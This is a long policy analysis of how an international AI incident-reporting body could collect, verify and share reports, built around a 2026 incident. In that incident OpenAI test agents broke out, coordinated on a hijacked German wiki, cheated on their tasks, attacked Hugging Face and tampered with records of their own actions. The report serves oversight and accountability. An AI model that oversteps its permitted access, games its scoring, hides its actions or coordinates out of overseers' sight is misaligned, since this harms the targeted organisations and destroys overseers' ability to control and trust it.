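A new body could base its incident reporting form on criteria the OECD has already selected. The OECD compiled 88 possible criteria from its system for classifying AI, its AI Incidents Monitor, its portal for product recalls and the AI Incident Database, and kept 29. Ten of the 29 appear in at least three of those sources, and the other 19 add details that the ten leave out.

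Only seven of the 29 are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster
- the type of harm

The optional criteria include the date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it. Making these details optional is sensible for a form that anyone can use, since a patient harmed by medical software may not know which model it contained. A notification between governments would need far more, because a state could otherwise fill in every mandatory field about OpenAI's agents without giving the company's name or the date.

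The requirement for supporting material is also a problem, because an early warning should not have to wait for documents. A company that had just found agents in control of a system on 5 July might have had nothing ready to attach. An international body could require the date, country, system and developer from the start, and ask for supporting material later. The OECD allows for changes of this kind, noting that other reporting systems may want to make more criteria mandatory.

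Reports to the body would also need some fields that the OECD form lacks. The form includes the date when an incident first occurred, but not the date when the company noticed it, which in OpenAI's case would have shown how long the warning signs had been visible. It has no separate field for countries that might be affected next. It covers military systems only by listing "national defense and border security" among the kinds of critical infrastructure that an incident might involve.

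Other parts of the form suit frontier incidents well. The severity scale includes "hazard" and "serious hazard", so a company could use it for a near miss. Optional fields cover the system's level of autonomy, interactions between AI systems, steps to reproduce the event and actions taken in response. OpenAI could have used all four to describe how its agents had worked together. A first notice would need only a few lines of the form, and the company could fill in the rest as the investigation progressed.

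## Who would have to be a member?

A reporting body could do useful work without the United States or China as members, but mostly on harms that appear once people are using AI systems. It would need the United States above all, and preferably China, to learn about failures inside the companies that build frontier AI.

### Where incidents arise

In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Just over half of the notable AI models the Panel counted came from the United States, and a third came from China. The table shows what share of each total the body's members would account for if every other country joined.

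| Countries that stay out | Computing power covered | Notable models covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| China | 85% | 67% |
| United States | 25% | 45% |
| Both | 10% | 12% |

These percentages are only a rough guide to where laboratory incidents happen, because much of the computing power serves customers rather than testing new models, and an American company can run a data centre abroad. The figure in the bottom row is probably too high. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models, so a body that included neither country would cover very little frontier AI.

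If only the United States joined, the body could in principle have received a notification of OpenAI's near miss on 5 July, but it would learn nothing from the Chinese government about similar failures in Chinese laboratories. If only China joined, the body would not receive the US government's account of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Other members could supply a little of the missing information. OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face break-in, and the UK's AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions by American models during its own tests. The Commission and the institute could pass on what they knew if their confidentiality rules allowed it, but neither is known to have heard about the near miss before the break-in.

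Harms from the use of AI are spread much more widely. The Panel considers countries in the global South especially vulnerable to misuse because they have less capacity to limit the damage. It also found that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may not fit local habits, as in an East African scam involving mobile money. A Kenyan regulator would probably notice such a scam long before a developer in California did. If the scammers used an open-weight model, its developer might never notice.

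For these incidents, the body would need as many members as possible, including countries with little expertise in AI. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Many of them have no office that could act as a national authority. Joining should therefore require little, perhaps only a named official who can send and receive reports.

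### Who would sit on the board

An organisation with more than a hundred members needs a smaller board to supervise its staff, propose a budget and update the list of reportable events. Existing organisations reserve some board seats for the countries that matter most to the technology.

Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board of Governors designates the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" to the next Board. It also designates the most advanced member state from any of eight regions not represented among the ten. All member states then elect another 22, with a fixed number of seats for most regions. The Board currently has 35 seats.

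The 193 member states of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, elect all 36 members of its Council. ICAO's *Council States 2025-2028* lists 10 countries of "chief importance in air transport" and 12 that contribute most to air navigation facilities. The other 14 provide geographic balance. Even an important country can lose its seat. Russia was once in the first group, according to infolotnicze.pl's *ICAO Assembly Elects New Council for Three-year Term*, but it failed to win re-election in 2022, after invading Ukraine.

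ICAO's method would be risky for an AI body. A majority of members could vote the United States off the board during a quarrel, and the United States might then stop reporting. Designation makes the leading countries' seats safer, but other countries have resented it since before the IAEA existed. According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), India's delegate warned in 1956 that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation".

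Mayhew's history of the Board also shows how hard it is to correct the balance later. In 1977 five African and Asian countries proposed more elected seats for their regions. The IAEA's members did not approve an enlargement to 43 seats until 1999, and it will not take effect until two-thirds of them formally accept it. By 2025, 68 of the 120 needed had done so. The number needed was 96 in 2007 and rises as new countries join.

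The IAEA's members could not agree on how to measure a country's importance. In 1988 a working group compared six ways of sharing out seats, including by population, nuclear power and financial contribution, and concluded that no single factor was enough. A later group largely agreed on the criteria for "most advanced" but not on how to weight them. AI would raise the same problem. The United States has five times China's share of measured computing power, but less than twice as many notable models.

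An AI board of 24 might have:

- four seats for the countries whose companies develop the most capable models
- six for those that contribute most to finding and analysing incidents, for example through a testing institute or a well-run reporting office
- fourteen for countries elected by region, where most users of AI live

Ten seats for the "most advanced" countries would make little sense when two countries are far ahead of the rest. The six seats for contributors resemble ICAO's second class of council seats, and a country without a large AI industry could earn one. The United Kingdom would have a good claim to one because of its AI Security Institute.

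The exact numbers matter less than the rules for changing them. A two-thirds vote of the members should be enough to change them, without a treaty amendment that every parliament has to consider. The body should also assign each country to a region when it joins. At the IAEA, a country that no regional group will admit cannot be elected to the Board. Kazakhstan waited more than 30 years before the Far East group accepted it in 2025, and 12 countries still have no group.

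The board should also have no say in whether a particular warning goes out. Otherwise, the countries with reserved seats could hold up warnings about their own companies.

### When the treaty should take effect

If the body were based on a treaty, negotiators would have to decide how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect, and whether particular countries must be among them. Requiring the most important countries to ratify reassures governments that do not want to be bound while their rivals are free, but it also lets any one of those countries keep the treaty from taking effect.

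The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, is the standard cautionary example. It bans all nuclear explosions but can take effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. According to Reaching Critical Will, these are the countries that had nuclear power or research reactors and belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the forum that negotiated the treaty.

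By September 2026 the treaty had 179 parties, but nine of the 44 were still not among them, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. One state's absence can encourage others. Russia, the ninth, revoked its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association. An older commentary from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described China as likely to ratify if the United States did.

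An AI treaty that named the United States and China as required members could get stuck in the same way, and the American government already opposes global governance of AI. There is also less reason to require them than in a nuclear test ban, where a country that stops testing may fall behind militarily if its rival continues. Reporting an AI incident brings some embarrassment and may reveal technical details, but a country can still benefit from exchanging reports with the countries that have joined.

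The IAEA's Statute involved the leading countries without giving any of them a veto. To take effect, it needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It opened for signature in October 1956 and took effect nine months later. This formula would work less well for AI, because the list would include only the United States and China, leaving little room for either to be absent. The Early Notification Convention could take effect once any three countries had joined. For an AI treaty, 20 ratifications from any countries would be enough to make exchanging incident reports worthwhile, and the United States and China could join later.

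Some work could begin before that. The countries that signed the test-ban treaty set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996, and it has been building the monitoring network since. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of a planned 321 stations, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some are in China and the United States, which have not ratified the treaty. But no member can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. An AI body could open a provisional office for voluntary reports while governments were still ratifying its treaty, but it would have no compulsory powers until the treaty took effect.

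### Should companies report directly?

The Panel found that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Companies usually know about a laboratory incident before any government does, so an international body could learn of incidents sooner if companies reported to it directly. The nuclear industry has an organisation that works this way.

Nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) on 15 May 1989, in response to Chernobyl. Its members are mainly companies that own or run plants. Membership is voluntary, but every operator belongs, according to the IAEA. WANO is not a regulator and has no direct association with governments.

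Members of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) have to report events that meet set criteria, Peter Prozesky, then its chief executive, explained in EPRI Journal's *Advancing Safety in a Growing, Interconnected Fleet* (2017). WANO's staff analyse the most important events and recommend precautions. Every four years, a team from WANO and from other operators visits each plant and checks, among other things, whether it has followed the recommendations. The head of the company then receives a confidential numerical rating. WANO keeps its reports on a members-only website.

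A similar association of AI companies could start without a treaty or the American government's approval. Its members could also speak to each other as engineers. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff could have asked their counterparts at Anthropic and Google whether those companies' agents had ever seized an internal system, and how the staff there had stopped them.

An association of companies can also bring in members from rival countries. An older forum for nuclear executives, run by an American industry institute, had largely excluded Russia and the former Soviet bloc. WANO took over the forum and opened it to everyone, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*. Chinese AI developers might find it easier to join a technical association than to report to a body with an American government seat.

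The main drawback of an association is that it would not necessarily inform governments about incidents. It could help OpenAI secure its tests without telling Australia that an agent had entered a government database. It would also have little power over a member that did not report incidents. Prozesky said that WANO still occasionally saw "silent" units, which reported no events in a year, and that it worked with them to improve. Those nuclear operators still answer to a regulator, but an AI company in the United States might not have one.

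AI companies also have more reason than nuclear operators to hide problems from each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, which power companies in different countries seldom do. Competition law may also limit what AI companies can discuss. Some already exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. But unlike WANO, the forum does not inspect its members.

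The body would also have to include members other than developers. Prozesky noted that WANO had no equipment suppliers as members and could influence them only through the operators. A body limited to frontier developers would similarly have left out Hugging Face, which discovered the break-in, and JFrog, which had to repair the flawed software.

As a compromise, companies could join an intergovernmental body without a vote. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has company members that take part in its technical work. AI companies could send each urgent report to their national authority and the international body at the same time. If a country had no national authority, the body would still receive the company's reports. American companies could take part even if the US government stayed out, though only voluntarily and as long as it did not object. Russia, which wants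 AI diplomacy to take place between governments, might resist giving companies any formal role.

### Reports from outsiders

The body should accept reports from governments that have not joined, as the IAEA's trafficking database does. This would let the United States send an urgent warning without becoming a member. Taiwan, which has a large technology industry but no seat at the UN, could also report incidents.

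Independent researchers can see things that companies and governments have missed or kept quiet, such as the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Their reports would vary in quality, and several people might describe the same event, so staff should treat the reports as leads and leave them out of the statistics until someone has confirmed them. The World Health Organization may also use reports from unofficial sources, but it must consult the country concerned.

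Employees may know the most about an incident and take the greatest risk by reporting it. Some of OpenAI's staff knew in May that agents had reached the internet, weeks before any outsider could have noticed. An international office could promise to keep an employee's name secret, but it could not stop the company from dismissing the employee if the name came out. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, but it does not list an international body. Members would therefore have to extend their own whistleblower laws to cover reports to the body, and employees in non-member countries would have no such protection.

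## How could an international body check a report?

An international body could do much of the checking from a distance, by questioning the government that sent a report and comparing its answers with what victims and outside researchers know. But to learn why an AI system behaved as it did, investigators need the developer's records, and only the company or a government with authority over it can give access to them. METR's investigation of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is the best test so far. In six days at OpenAI's offices, three people reconstructed what about 1,200 agents had done, but their agreement with the company did not cover why its staff had let the agents continue.

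### Six powers, from a question to an inspection

| Power | Existing example | Does the country have to agree each time? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a government questions | WHO, under Article 10 of the health regulations | No, and it owes a reply within 24 hours |
| Use unofficial sources | WHO, under Article 9 | No, but WHO must ask the government before acting |
| Join a national investigation | Accredited representatives after air accidents | No, if the joining country has a listed connection to the aircraft |
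| Request records | The duty to share information after air accidents | No, though countries can opt out of the rule |
| Visit | Chemical weapons fact-finding missions | Yes |
| Inspect without consent | Chemical weapons challenge inspections | No, but no country has ever requested one |

Article 9 of the International Health Regulations lets WHO use reports from sources other than the government concerned, such as newspapers, doctors and other countries. WHO must assess such a report and ask the government to verify it before acting on it. Article 10 gives the government 24 hours to acknowledge the request and supply the information it has. WHO must also offer to help assess the risk. If the government declines the offer and the danger is great enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries, so a government gains little by ignoring WHO's request.

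WHO used these powers at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website. WHO asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received some on 3 January. The regulations let WHO get an answer without a formal notification, but gave it no way to check whether the answer was complete.

After Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, an AI body with the same powers could have asked the government of every country with a frontier developer whether any company there was running hacking tests that week. The American government would have had to pass the question on to companies that had no general duty to answer. Even so, the question might have prompted OpenAI to search its own systems before its monitoring raised the alert of 19 July.

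Outsiders can learn much more by joining an investigation. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes the country where an aircraft crashes responsible for investigating. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the airline's home country, can each appoint an accredited representative. These representatives can visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see the evidence and comment on the draft report. A country whose citizens died can send an expert with narrower rights. Any country that holds relevant information must give it to the investigators on request. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and the Annex keeps it separate from proceedings to assign blame.

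Annex 13 would need a large change for AI, with the developer's country leading the investigation and affected countries appointing representatives. After a crash, most of the evidence is in the country where the aircraft came down, but when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government database, most of it was in the United States. The Annex also gives investigative rights to countries, not to ICAO, so an AI treaty would have to extend them to the international body's own staff.

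The government leading an investigation might want to protect its own company, and accredited representatives would have limited power to prevent that. In a more extreme case from aviation, Iran led the investigation after its own forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020. Specialists in Paris did not read the flight recorders until July.

There is also seldom an AI investigation to join. No American agency investigates AI accidents to learn from them. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries into the Hugging Face incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Most of these could end in penalties or lawsuits, and enforcement officials would not normally let a foreign representative sit in.

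An international body's visits to a site depend on consent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 to establish whether toxic chemicals had been used in the Syrian war. Syria agreed to the mission, which had no mandate to say who was responsible. After an attack on the town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the team reached Damascus within about a week but did not get to the site until 21 April. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used. For some other attacks, the team never reached the site and relied on interviews, medical records and samples collected by others.

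The treaty also allows challenge inspections, the strongest power in the table. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block an inspection only by a vote of three-quarters of its members within 12 hours. The inspected country cannot refuse, but it can negotiate the site's boundary and take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them inside. It can also protect secrets by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers.

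No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. A country that did so might find nothing, damage its relations with the other country and face a similar demand in return. The treaty's rules would also work poorly at an AI company, where nearly all the evidence is on computers, whereas inspectors at a chemical plant can take samples even when the computers are off. The main break-in at Hugging Face lasted about three days, less than the 108 hours that a country may take before opening a site to inspectors. A country can also refuse entry despite a right to inspect, as North Korea did to the IAEA in 1993.

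### What evidence there is, and how soon it disappears

| Evidence | Who holds it | How it can be lost | Who can interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of what agents did and wrote | Developer | Interrupted runs, system resets, changes made by agents | AI researchers, usually with AI tools |
| Messages and files that agents left for each other | Developer or the owner of an outside website | Repairs and clean-ups | Researchers who know the agents' tasks |
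| Security and network logs | Developer, victims and cloud companies | Routine deletion | Security investigators |
| Model versions and training records | Developer | Deletion of older versions | A small number of specialists, mostly at AI companies |
| Staff messages and records of decisions | Developer | Automatic deletion, departure of staff | Investigators used to interviewing witnesses |
| Records of computing use | Developer and cloud companies | Routine deletion | Data-centre engineers |

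The developer holds some of the evidence in every row, and it is usually the only holder of two of the most important kinds, model versions and staff decisions. Victims can document the damage and the route an intruder took. Hugging Face could do both in July, but it could not tell from its records what the agents were trying to achieve or who at OpenAI had seen a warning.

The day after the near miss of 5 July, OpenAI replaced the software that the agents had taken over with a fresh installation, which erased every message they had left there. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the erasure was a side effect of the repair. The company had good reason to hurry, but METR later saw only one transcript from before the erasure and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July. Requiring companies to copy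 an affected system before repairing it would add little work. The rule would have to apply from the moment of discovery, because even a 24-hour deadline for answering questions could have come too late.

The agents also threatened the evidence by experimenting with altering the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 successful cases, spread over roughly 7% of the transcripts. All were small tests and easy to recognise. The investigators found no successful attempt to delete messages but could not rule one out. By 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the systems that stored the messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages for the investigation until the next day.

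A company can also send an honest report that leaves out the most important fact. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, describes how each team saw a different problem in the agents' activity. A researcher reading a transcript saw odd model behaviour, a security team saw suspicious use of passwords, and the engineers running the service saw an outage. OpenAI acknowledges that the people leading the response on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board, although other staff had seen it in May and again in June. A report filed by the response leaders that day would have described a software flaw and a seized system, and a reader abroad would have had no reason to doubt it. That reader would have needed to ask whether anyone else at the company had seen anything similar.

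### METR's investigation

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and the two agreed terms on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had worked out that its agents were responsible. Two METR employees investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They were due to spend two days on the premises, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August to look at more data. The report came out four weeks after the agreement. In aviation, investigators must produce a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to finish the final one within a year.

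The agreement's seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' activity in May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's research systems.

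The team worked from two main collections. The first was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 separate messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The team could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for each set of data.

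Their main findings were:

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.
- The unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.
- Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and went looking for a way to cheat.
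- Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.
- In three to six cases an agent briefly considered alerting a person. None did.

The investigation changed the explanation of the incident. In July OpenAI had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents already had a way to work out the answers, but believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack served no purpose. A regulator who relied on the first account might have told other developers to guard their answer keys, which would have missed much of the problem.

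METR also showed how an outsider can test whether a company has handed over everything relevant. OpenAI first selected and supplied about 285 transcripts. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the selected transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided about 1,200 more, chosen by a simple search that METR could follow. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team found a likely author for 99.

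One failure in a sample of 100 is consistent with true coverage as low as about 95%, which is still very good. The test's weakness is that both collections came from OpenAI. It could detect transcripts missing from one collection when the messages were in the other, but it could not detect an event missing from both.

Nobody could have read all this material in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The team therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model produced more than a thousand pages, made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it disguised a harmful change to Hugging Face's code. The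 investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR kept the right to tell readers whether OpenAI had cut anything important, and it stated that OpenAI had not, apart from cuts noted in the text. The investigators also wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders next time, and that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and cuts, though they stood by their conclusions.

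### Why critics want a different investigation

METR was explicit that its work was not a root-cause investigation, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research group. The terms excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into other systems, and how well the company had responded.

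METR had described a fuller investigation just before this one began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. They might also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected this to take weeks or months.

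Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators should begin with what managers decided, because an investigation built around the model's behaviour helps the company present the event as new and unforeseeable. They use OpenAI's own disclosures to reconstruct 64 days of events, from the first observation on 26 May to 29 July, when the company found a last research model still running. During that time, staff advised against stopping the test, made partial repairs and restarted it. Nguyen and colleagues consider these ordinary failures of operations and security, for which the law can already hold a company accountable.

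Tucker and colleagues made much the same objection to the Panel's brief. It is stronger here, because METR had access to the people concerned but the agreement barred it from examining their decisions. But an investigation can cover both the model and the managers. Air accident investigators ask what the pilots did, how the aircraft was designed and what the airline's managers knew, and usually find that all three contributed.

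Singh takes a position between the two. He values METR's reconstruction but argues that independent evaluators need enough time to verify their evidence, a remit that includes company decisions, and access that continues even when their conclusions are unwelcome. The decision to restart on 7 July especially concerns him, because repairing a service can look like enough reason to continue when the earlier failure should have raised doubts about the whole test. He wants companies to record the evidence and reasons behind any such decision, which would also give an investigator a record to check.

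### What an international investigator would have needed

The most urgent need was an order to preserve evidence. A group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records, but only after the incident had become public, and by then the early messages were gone. An international body could not issue such an order to an American company. Either the national authority would have to issue one automatically as soon as a company reported an event, or companies would have to agree in advance to preserve evidence as a condition of their licence or membership.

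An investigator would also have needed to run the research model. METR could not, because OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and closed off access even to its own researchers. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it means nobody outside OpenAI can test whether the model would have done something worse in other circumstances. A possible solution is to keep a sealed copy and let investigators run it on isolated computers with the company's staff present.

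The training records matter because OpenAI has published its own explanation and nobody has checked it. The company found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during one training run that contributed to the model, and that training had rewarded some of this cheating. It also believes that agents learned to contact one another because it had trained some of them to work in teams. If that is right, every developer that trains agents in teams should look for the same effect. An outside investigator could repeat the analysis on the same records and look for other explanations.

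OpenAI's remedies need checking too. According to Singh, the company tested its current monitors, which read what models write as they reason, on records of the incident. OpenAI says the monitors would have raised an alarm over a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, but also that it used hindsight from the incident to improve them for its review. A monitor tuned on an incident will do well on that incident, so the investigator should test it on cases its designers have not seen.

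An investigator would have to interview the staff who judged the June alert and the people who approved the restart, as well as researchers. Those witnesses would need protection from dismissal. Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The investigator would also want records from Hugging Face, Modal, JFrog and the owners of the other accounts, because those records are the only evidence in the case that did not come from OpenAI.

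The body would have to control its own report. The company could point out errors and identify trade secrets, but the investigators would decide what to publish and could add questions as they found new evidence. Annex 13 offers a sensible compromise for disagreements. Countries that took part in an investigation have 60 days to comment on the draft, and if the lead investigator rejects a comment, the country can ask to have it attached to the final report.

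These checks take expertise that a small international office would not have. The office could borrow specialists from national bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, much as the OPCW relies on laboratories in its member countries to test samples. The OPCW sends the same sample to at least two laboratories. An AI body could likewise give the same transcripts to two teams that use models from different developers, excluding the company under investigation. If both teams reached the same conclusion, it would depend less on the reliability of a single model.

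Access on this scale may become easier to get. Singh reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to employees', and that OpenAI supports a provision for mandatory independent verification in the proposed US FRONTIER Act. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that it was critical for policymakers to have reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). If the promises become law, an international body could ask to send a representative with the national evaluators, which would be far simpler than negotiating its own right of entry.

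### Could anyone detect an unreported incident?

Outsiders can sometimes detect an incident that leaves public traces. Reuters reported that researchers discovered the hijacked German wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. Linking the edits to a company took further investigation. According to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Agents Break Out of Testing and Hijack German Wiki*, much of the activity came from Microsoft computers of a kind that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards. Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* reports that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it.

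Volunteers have since looked for more. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group called Swarmchasers that had traced probable agent activity to at least 14 websites by September, including one for a high school chemistry class. Most finds were a handful of posts, and the volunteers usually could not tell which company's agents had written them. An international body could ask the governments of all countries with frontier developers to check such a lead, as WHO would under Article 10. A company that recognised its own agents would then have to admit it or lie to its government.

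Unofficial sources need checking before anyone acts on them. The OECD's monitor has at least two machine-written entries about the takeover of the German wiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the takeover to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. The takeover happened in 2026, so an official who trusted these dates could have asked OpenAI about two incidents that never occurred.

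None of these methods would have revealed the near miss of 5 July, because its traces were inside OpenAI. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* states that the world knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents happened to attack another company.

Research on verifying AI agreements offers limited help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check that others were following rules on large-scale AI development and use. It describes security features built into AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. It concludes that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches, but that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been rigorously tested.

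Most of these methods are designed to show how a company uses its computing power. They would have done little to detect the break-in in July, because OpenAI had approved the tests in which its agents misbehaved. A monitor would have had to examine what each agent was doing, which is far more intrusive and which OpenAI itself did not manage at the time.

Computing records would be more useful for checking a report that a company had already made. They could show when the company stopped a test, whether the test restarted and which models were still running. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it had deactivated the research model behind the attack. According to a timeline by Nguyen and colleagues, the company found a last active research model on 29 July, though they do not say whether it was the same one. Records kept by a cloud company or a trusted monitor could have shown within hours whether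 it was.

Employees and outside reviewers are the most promising sources for incidents that never leave a company. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. Regular reviews of this kind could find incidents that a company had misjudged or overlooked, but the companies took part voluntarily and could stop.

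A company's logs may hold incidents that it does not know about. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its past test runs, and it found six, across three incidents, in which its models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. An international body could make such searches routine. When one developer reported a new kind of failure, the body would send a description to the national authorities, which would ask every other developer to search its records for the same pattern and reply by a fixed date, even if it found nothing.

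## Who would be allowed to read the reports?

Different parts of an AI incident report would suit different readers. A warning is useful only if many people see it, but a description of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. An international body would therefore need confidentiality tiers, which set who can read each part of a report and for how long. The rules for disease outbreaks are the best model for warnings, the chemical weapons treaty for protecting secrets, and the aviation rules for publishing investigators' findings.

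### What needs protecting, and what secrecy costs

| Information | Protected from | Who loses if it stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired flaws in software | Criminals and hostile states | Everyone who runs the same software |
| Methods the agents used | People who want to build attacking agents | Defenders and other developers |
| Trade secrets | Competitors | Researchers looking for the cause |
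| Personal data | Fraudsters and the press | People who don't know that someone has used their accounts |
| Intelligence sources | The government or company under observation | Governments deciding whether to believe a warning |
| Admissions of fault | Prosecutors and people who sue | Victims who want compensation |

In its first public statement on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, on 21 July, OpenAI mentioned a flaw in third-party software without naming the product. It named JFrog's Artifactory a week later. The delay gave JFrog time to work on a fix, but other companies using Artifactory would not have known they were at risk unless JFrog warned them privately.

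Trade secrets are harder to judge from outside. Wijk and colleagues put more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning in a private report to OpenAI, over three times as many as the company let them publish. OpenAI also removed part of the name that one agent had given itself, citing intellectual property. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Without them, outsiders can't tell how far the wording encouraged the agents to cheat. Hugging Face had published a more technical account, with lines of code, four weeks earlier.

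Governments without AI laboratories have the least access. Even in the United States, a coalition of 15 states had to demand information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A small country would have much less influence over the company.

Publicity also brings help from people whom no official list of readers would include. Arnold and Llerena observe that academics, employees of rival companies and sceptics online asked many of the most useful questions about the break-in. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement.

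### Three sets of rules in force

Article 11 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) offers governments some confidentiality in return for reporting early. WHO must send other countries, in confidence, what they need to respond to a health risk. But it cannot make a country's own notification generally available to them until one of these conditions applies:

- WHO has declared an international emergency
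- WHO has confirmed that the disease or contamination is spreading between countries
- control measures are unlikely to work, or the country can't carry them out
- the movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international controls

WHO must consult the country before sharing the information, but it does not need the country's consent. Once it has shared the information with governments, it may also tell the public if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. A government that does not report an event gets less protection, because the four conditions do not apply to information WHO gets from doctors or newspapers.

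WHO posts warnings for governments on a restricted website. From January 2013 to February 2014 it followed 273 events and listed 56 of them there, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Glossary 5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise*. Many of the others may have turned out to be minor, but governments that could not see them had to trust WHO's judgement.

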